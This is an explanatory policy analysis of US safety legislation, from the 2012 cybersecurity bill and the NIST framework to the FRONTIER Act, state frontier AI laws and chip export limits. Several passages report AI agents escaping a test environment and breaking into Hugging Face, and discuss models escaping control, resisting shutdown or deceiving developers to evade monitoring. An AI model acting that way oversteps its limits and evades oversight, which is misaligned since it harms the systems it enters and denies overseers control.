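Sponsors could not find 60 votes, so they made the standards voluntary in the summer of 2012. Companies that opted in would get some protection from lawsuits after an attack, faster security clearances and priority for technical help. Lieberman said he had accepted the change reluctantly, because companies that opted out could save money by neglecting security and could pressure others to do the same (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber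 Networks*).

The concession did not win over the main opponents. Dark Reading's *While federal officials plea for legislation, Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind* reported that some businesses still feared too much regulation. Baker (2012), in *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?*, argued that the Chamber simply wanted the bill to fail. He estimated that leaders of both parties had endorsed about two-thirds of the bill's basic ideas. Republicans complained that the majority leader, Harry Reid, was rushing them, while Reid accused them of trying to add amendments on abortion and health care.

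On 2 August the Senate voted 52–46 for cloture, eight short of the 60 votes needed. Two weeks later a virus erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In September and October attackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of large American banks. Lieberman and Intelligence Committee chair Dianne Feinstein cited both attacks when the Senate reconsidered the bill in November (Congressional Record, *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, 2012). The vote was 51–47, so the attacks had not increased support for the bill, perhaps because the worst damage was overseas and the banks recovered.

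### What Obama's order changed

Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. In it, he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops technical standards, to write a cybersecurity framework with industry. He also directed agencies that already regulated infrastructure to check whether their rules were strong enough. An order could not give companies the bill's protection from lawsuits or change the laws on sharing information. In December 2015, Congress passed an information-sharing law with legal protection for participating companies, as part of a large spending bill.

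NIST published the framework a year after the order. It groups security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company compares what it does now with what it wants to achieve, then decides which gaps to close first. A water utility using the framework might find that it has no complete list of the computers that control its pumps, but no one could fine it for failing to make one.

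The research firm Gartner estimated that about 30 percent of American organizations were using the framework by 2015, though "using" could mean anything from rebuilding a security program to consulting a checklist. In 2017 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework, but it remained voluntary for companies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried for years to find out how widely critical industries had adopted the cybersecurity framework. In 2018 it found that none of the responsible agencies had an adequate way to measure adoption, according to PubKGroup's *Agencies Haven't Gauged Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Thoroughly, Says GAO*. Officials said this was because the framework was voluntary. By 2020, two of nine agencies had developed ways to measure adoption.

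GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had measured adoption of the framework in only three of 16 sectors and had identified improvements in two. The clearest result was the Environmental Protection Agency's finding of a 32 percent increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities. But the country has about 50,000 community water systems, and there was no comparison group to show what the 146 utilities would have done without the framework. In January 2025 the Agriculture Department still did not know how far food and farming businesses had adopted the framework, partly because the businesses were unwilling to share the information.

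Because the program was voluntary, agencies had little power to demand evidence that companies had improved their security, so officials could not tell Congress which sectors needed stronger rules. These audits do not prove that the framework failed, since companies may have made improvements without telling the government.

### How some of the duties became binding

In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers lined up at gas stations. The attackers got in through an old account that required only a password. The federal government already had voluntary guidelines for pipelines, which drew on the NIST framework.

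Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours and to name a security coordinator. In July it required specific protective measures. It could act quickly because Congress had given it emergency powers over transportation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A year after the July requirements, following complaints from the industry, the TSA replaced many of the detailed instructions with goals that companies could meet in their own ways.

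Cybersecurity rules for water systems had a different outcome. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, relying on an existing drinking-water law. Three states sued, a federal court put the policy on hold, and the EPA withdrew it. The EPA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) both wanted to replace voluntary security measures with binding ones, but Congress had given TSA much clearer authority.

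The Colonial attack also strengthened the case for a reporting law covering many industries, as did SolarWinds, a hacking campaign discovered in December 2020 that had reached several federal agencies through commercial software. A bipartisan Senate bill would have required companies to report serious attacks. Business groups objected to a proposed 24-hour deadline and got 72 hours instead, but sponsors failed to attach the bill to the 2021 defense authorization act. Joe Biden's administration wanted mandatory reporting, but its Justice Department criticized the bill because reports would not go directly to the FBI.

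Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which raised fears of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Within a week, the Senate unanimously passed a cybersecurity bill, and Congress put its reporting duties into a must-pass spending bill that Biden signed on 15 March. The law requires companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. If a company fails to report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can demand information and take the case to court through the Justice Department. But the law doesn't require companies to meet any security standard, as the original 2012 bill would have done through its central duty.

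The reporting duties were still not in force in November 2026. Congress had left CISA to define which companies and attacks the law covers. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that the agency missed its legal deadline and that the Homeland Security shutdown caused further delay. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The agency had estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported on 10 November that the review had not finished. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Biden signed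 the law.

### Do disasters produce safety laws?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden and fairly rare events that cause harm and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organized around earthquake safety and had proposals to offer. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 helped end a long deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Birkland's work suggests that a disaster is most useful to a group already prepared to use it.

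Looking only at safety laws overstates how much disasters influence Congress, because it leaves out the disasters that did not lead to a law. The Newtown shooting, for example, did not produce a federal background-check law. The table below adds two mine explosions and a train derailment to the events already described.

| Event | Harm in the United States | New federal safety law | Time from event to signature |
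|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | 73 to over 100 deaths | Yes | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | At least 17 infants with deformities | Yes | About 3 months |
| GM admits investigating Nader, March 1966 | No deaths from the event itself | Yes | 6 months |
| Sago mine explosion, January 2006 | 12 deaths | Yes | About 5 months |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, April 2010 | 29 deaths | No | |
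| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | Fuel shortages | Yes, for reporting | About 10 months |
| East Palestine derailment, February 2023 | Chemical release, no immediate deaths | None by January 2025 | |

The mine explosions are useful to compare because they happened in the same industry and the same state, West Virginia. After Sago, legislators from both parties and the main mining association supported a law on emergency plans and rescue equipment. After Upper Big Branch, where more people died, Democrats proposed a bill that would have imposed more on the industry, with tougher penalties and stronger protection for miners who reported dangers. Mining companies and most Republicans opposed it. The House voted 214–193 for the bill in December 2010, but it failed because the procedure used required a two-thirds majority.

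East Palestine had most of the conditions Kingdon thought necessary. A freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio, and the state's two senators, one from each party, introduced a rail safety bill within a month. Biden endorsed it, and a Senate committee approved it 16–11. Railroads objected to several provisions, including a minimum crew size, and neither chamber voted on the bill before that Congress ended. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration used its existing powers to require at least two crew members on most trains.

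Disasters seem to make safety laws more likely, particularly when a bill is ready and its opponents have lost public sympathy. They can also change a law's contents, as the elixir deaths did. But a disaster is not enough to produce a law, and the 1966 case suggests that one is not always necessary. It is harder to say how many laws would never have passed without disasters. Cavers expected a drug law anyway, and Congress might eventually have regulated car design even if General Motors had left Nader alone.

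The effects of disaster and advocacy are also hard to separate. Thalidomide had little effect on Congress until Kefauver told reporters about it, and the investigation of Nader became a national scandal because Ribicoff's subcommittee held a televised hearing. In both cases, it was mainly legislators, journalists and activists who turned events into pressure for a law. Kennedy and Johnson supported stronger rules, but Kennedy's officials had recently helped weaken the drug bill, and Congress went further than Johnson had asked.

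Carter's and Obama's failures are reasonable evidence that a president's support cannot easily replace a focusing event when industry is united against a bill. They are only two cases, though, and both presidents faced other obstacles. If the AI incidents of 2026 have opened a policy window, a president could help most by getting a finished bill to committee before that window closes.

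## What has presidential support or opposition done to federal AI bills?

By early December 2026, no president had signed a law placing safety duties on frontier AI developers. Joe Biden called for AI legislation but did not make a frontier safety bill a priority. Donald Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress declined even though his party controlled both chambers. His opposition to federal safety rules has probably had more effect than his requests, because enacting a bill over his veto takes many more Republican votes than passing one he would sign.

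### Early requests and the fight over state laws

In July 2023 Biden said that managing the risks of AI would require new laws. In his State of the Union address the following March, he asked Congress for more specific measures against other harms, namely protecting children's privacy online and banning AI voice impersonation, but Congress did neither that year.

Senators were meanwhile working on safety bills. A Senate committee approved a bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on AI innovation and accountability. A bipartisan group also proposed a bill, published on GovInfo, to create an AI Safety Review Office that would oversee frontier models and advanced chips. The group introduced it in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended, so even strong presidential support was unlikely to save it.

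Trump supported a narrower bill that became law, the Take It Down Act, but his support probably did not decide the outcome. The act requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. The Senate had already passed it unanimously when Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he looked forward to signing it. The House passed it 409–2 the next month, and he signed it in May.

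Republicans then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied this moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could survive the Byrd rule and pass with a simple majority. Senior Trump officials supported the moratorium, but it failed. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, attributes the failure partly to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who argued that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed a law on children's online safety. Several Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

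On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove it once supporters saw they would lose. Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later. He had not made the moratorium a condition of his signature, so the vote is weak evidence about what he could have won by insisting on it.

That November Trump pushed harder, publicly asking Congress to put a single national AI standard into the defense authorization act. Republican leaders could not find enough support and left it out. He then signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and called on Congress to replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

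The White House published its own plan for that standard on 20 March 2026. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, and favored existing agencies and industry-led standards. It asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave states their general consumer and child protection laws. Blackburn, whose objection had helped defeat the moratorium, drafted a bill that combined preemption with the children's safety law she had wanted. The draft also included an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems for severe risks.

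The White House had learned from the moratorium that it needed to offer something in return for preemption. But more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had written to Trump that month objecting to his interference with state AI bills, so his support did not settle the issue even within his own party.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the main safety bill, two days after news of a Trump executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. It would also block state laws on AI model development for three years.

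On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped introduce the bill, called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

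The duties depend on a developer's size. The thresholds below come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the duties come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties, added to those of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
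| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed outside organization continuing access to assess whether the safety measures are good enough |

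The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and "loss of control". The Hugging Face break-in would probably count, but the bill does not define "loss of control".

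The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. To guard against this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the outside organizations would judge whether the largest developers' measures work. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying it takes a great deal of judgment, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened before.

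If one of these organizations decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing and go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the reporting and audit rules.

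The bill therefore contains all three parts of a mandatory AI safety regime. But the Secretary serves the president, and the summary mentions no requirement that the Secretary issue an order after a referral. A president who thought the danger was exaggerated could leave the power unused. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who wanted to act would be unable to use other federal powers to do so.

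The duties would also take time to come into effect. If a president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the minimum requirements. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The long delay over cyber incident reporting suggests that an agency can miss such deadlines by years.

### The dispute over preemption

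The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. The bill's summary gives no time limit, though news reports and critics continued to describe a three-year limit.

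Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave certain states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, by CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The group also estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's assumptions. The small-business argument is also weak against the state frontier laws, which apply mainly to large developers.

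Opponents think a federal law would set a ceiling on protection and that Congress would be slow to raise it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a June letter that companies would use even a three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court. One signer, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

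Trahan has moved toward these critics. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

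Suppose federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24. The state could not add its shorter deadline under the July version, but developers would have to meet it if the federal law were a floor. The case would be harder to settle if the state also required reports on fewer kinds of incident, because officials or courts would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would make that decision.

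A floor makes the bill easier for many Democrats to support, but it does not give the White House and much of the industry what they wanted from federal legislation. The bill may therefore lose some of the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

### Trump's opposition in September 2026

The break-ins that summer and public warnings from AI companies created the kind of opening that had helped earlier safety laws, and several bills were ready. But in mid-September Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous regulatory power over the companies.

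House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill seemed to have enough support. Thune, by then the majority leader, was still working with Klobuchar on an AI bill but doubted that it would gain support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said there was too little time for a vote.

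Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to design the rules first. Josh Hawley of Missouri promoted a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to have the Energy Department test advanced models. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by companies. He thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

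It is unclear how much of this delay Trump caused. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September, so the bill was already stuck before he posted. The election was seven weeks away, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to any weak federal standard that overrode state laws. Even a supportive president might not have gotten a bill through by November. But Trump's opposition removed an important source of pressure. Johnson controlled the House floor and had no reason to schedule a bill that split his party and that the president disliked. Two weeks later, the administration could cite a voluntary accord with AI companies as an alternative to a law.

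### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a poor measure of support for frontier safety rules, because the question also covered data centers, which many voters oppose over electricity prices and land use. A more direct measure is an October survey cited by National Law Review, in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation.

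The most concrete measure of what Trump's opposition could do to a bill is the number of extra Republican votes its sponsors would need. If every Democrat supports a bill and Trump signs it, sponsors need only four Republican senators, about one in eleven, to reach cloture. If he vetoes it, they need 11 Republican senators, or one in four, and 28 to 31 House Republicans, about one in six, to override the veto. The House figure is a range because Lau and colleagues' count, which gave the Democrats 259 seats, was still missing three seats on 1 December.

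Four Republicans who will still be in the Senate had AI bills written or in progress in September: Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz. Four Republican votes would be enough for cloture if every Democrat voted yes, but the senators' bills are very different, and a senator who supports a testing program does not necessarily support fines and stop orders. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If five Democrats rejected a bill because it overrode their states' laws, sponsors would need nine Republicans to end debate.

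Democrats haven't agreed on a bill either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdictions. Democrats tried to avoid similar disputes on health care in 2009. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, may help members write bills, but it cannot send them to the floor for a vote.

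Democrats can act sooner through oversight. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Subpoenas give them some access to information without Trump's signature, but cannot set safety standards or stop a dangerous model.

### How far should a federal law go?

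Several rival proposals would do less than the FRONTIER Act, or much more.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican | Make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell, likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee | Set enforceable federal safety standards; require independent audits before release and reports of incidents |
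| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public |

The Kill Switch Act is the easiest proposal to explain, and Republicans have supported versions of the idea. But a kill switch works only if someone notices the danger in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. The Act's shutdown power could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce Department issue emergency orders. Cantwell's framework would require audits before release, when they can still prevent harm, but it is still a set of principles rather than a bill.

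Sanders and Casar's bill would go furthest. It defines superintelligence to include systems that can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a person tries to shut them down. Supporters think developers should not build such systems until the government can control them. But a senator who wants modest rules would prefer current law to a pause, so this bill has the worst prospects in the Senate.

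Opponents of federal mandates argue that rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Companies would have to divert engineers to compliance, wait for auditors and perhaps withhold a model during a government review. If a Chinese developer gained the lead as a result, the United States would have less influence over how the technology develops and less military advantage from it. The March framework includes a similar argument for limiting regulation.

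The argument applies much more to some of these proposals than to others. Johnson was criticizing a moratorium, and the Sanders and Casar bill would impose one, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, for which paying an auditor is a small expense. An emergency order could cause a serious delay, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who helped introduce the bill, defends the spending threshold because it spares startups. The strongest version of the argument is that officials would later expand a modest law, though the bill lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them.

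### Chip limits in the defense bill

Congress has come closer to restricting Trump's choices on chip exports. The Commerce Department can allow or block sales of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to limit that power with the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defense bill. That December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

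Supporters returned to the defense bill in July 2026 with three new measures, which Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its version 219–206 eight days later (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

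In November a scandal weakened the measures' most powerful opponent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Huang testified that he had never believed she was a spy. The board reinstated him after 11 days, following pressure from Trump. Lau and colleagues say his return added momentum to the push for limits. Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding restrictions to the defense bill.

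On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders whose approval the three measures needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
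- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign companies. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines, so companies could do it with US permission.

The final defense bill had not yet come out, and both chambers still had to pass it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign it almost regardless of its contents, because Trump wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). That is likely but not certain, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. An override could be harder this time if the final bill is as partisan as the version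 the House passed in July.

Even if the measures become law, they will only partly test whether Congress can bind a reluctant president. Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, and the H200 chips he allowed are a generation older, so the sales ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind. If he signed it in December 2026 and it lasted only 18 months, it would expire in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. The tracking requirement and the equipment limits would constrain the administration and companies more.

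The strongest objection to the limits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, would gain a protected home market in which to improve its own chips. The equipment restrictions partly address this, since Huawei would find it harder to supply that market if Chinese factories could not buy or maintain the best machines.

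The chip measures advanced in 2026 because the bills were ready, a scandal had damaged their main opponent, and leaders in both parties wanted them. Republicans also had reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Rules for American AI developers do not yet have that support from both parties' leaders. Fear of losing to China leads many legislators to support chip limits, but it also makes some of them reluctant to regulate AI companies at home. The House's defense bill did include a program for reporting AI incidents, but only for systems that the Defense Department develops, buys or uses.

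## How have governors shaped the state AI safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding safety duties for frontier developers, but Congress has not. The governors of California and New York signed their laws only after legislators gave up much of what they had first passed. The governor of Illinois signed a law that goes further than either, apparently without asking for changes.

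### Why a veto threat can change a bill

The political scientist Charles Cameron explained this kind of negotiation in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). He wrote about presidents, but governors have a similar veto power. In Krehbiel's pivotal politics model, everyone knows what everyone else will accept, so legislators have no reason to send a president a bill he will veto. Cameron argued that vetoes happen anyway because legislators are unsure how much the president will accept, and the president gains by seeming harder to please than he is.

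Suppose again that AI safety rules fall on a line where 0 is current law, which imposes no duties. Legislators want a law at 80 but don't have the votes to override a veto. They think there is a 70 percent chance that the governor is flexible and would sign anything up to 90. Otherwise the governor is resistant and would sign nothing above 50.

If legislators have only one attempt, they send the bill at 80, because a 70 percent chance of 80 is worth 56 to them on average, while the bill at 50 is certain to become law and is worth 50. If the governor threatens a veto and legislators lower their estimate of the chance that the governor is flexible to 50 percent, the bill at 80 is worth only 40. They then pass the bill at 50, so the threat moves the law by 30 points without a veto.

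Legislators will discount such threats because a flexible governor, whose ideal law is at 45, also prefers 50 to 80 and might be bluffing. An actual veto is more convincing because it leaves the governor without any law for a while. If it persuades legislators that the governor is resistant, they can pass 50 the following year. The chance to try again also gives them a reason to start with a strict bill. Even if they think the governor is equally likely to be flexible or resistant, sending 80 first and 50 after a veto is worth 65 on average, assuming that legislators don't mind the delay and a flexible governor signs the first bill.

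### How Newsom and Hochul bargained

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 of the Assembly's 80 members.

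Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. He announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design workable rules.

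Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and the Senate approved it 29–8 in its final vote. The law's opening findings endorse the expert group's principles and cite its report. According to a news article republished in meetrajeshwar's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), Wiener also worked with Newsom's office and approached the large AI companies directly. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

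SB 53 fits Cameron's account of a legislature passing a weaker bill after a veto, but it doesn't resolve Newsom's main stated objection, which was that the vetoed bill applied only to the largest models. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, and its main duties fall only on those developers whose revenue exceeds a threshold. Newsom's experts may have changed his mind about size thresholds, but it seems more likely that the burden on developers had mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

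In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul won changes to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act without vetoing it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace nearly all of the act's text with the wording of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, and the two sides seemed to be at a stalemate.

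They settled through a chapter amendment, a common device in New York in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes in the next session. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, writing in her memo that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which repealed the first version of the act and replaced it with a new one.

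### What the bargaining removed and added

The table compares the bills the two legislatures first passed with the laws that followed. All four apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The details of the enacted laws come from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The details of the first New York version come from the Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

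| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
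| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The loss of the release ban is probably the most important change. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and releases it anyway. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release if the risk was unreasonable. Under the final version, the release breaks the act only if it violates the developer's own safety framework. SB 53 works the same way. Both laws penalize developers for failing to publish required documents or report incidents, misleading the public, or ignoring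 their own frameworks.

The revenue test also leaves out well-funded companies that have little revenue. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent $300 million on training would have had to follow the first version of the RAISE Act. Under the final version, it must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but it does not have to write a safety framework.

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The first version of the RAISE Act covered stolen model weights, failed safety controls and a model acting on its own, as long as the event was evidence of increased risk. In the final act, as in SB 53, theft of weights or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in of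 July 2026 would probably have qualified under the first version, but it is doubtful that it would under the final act.

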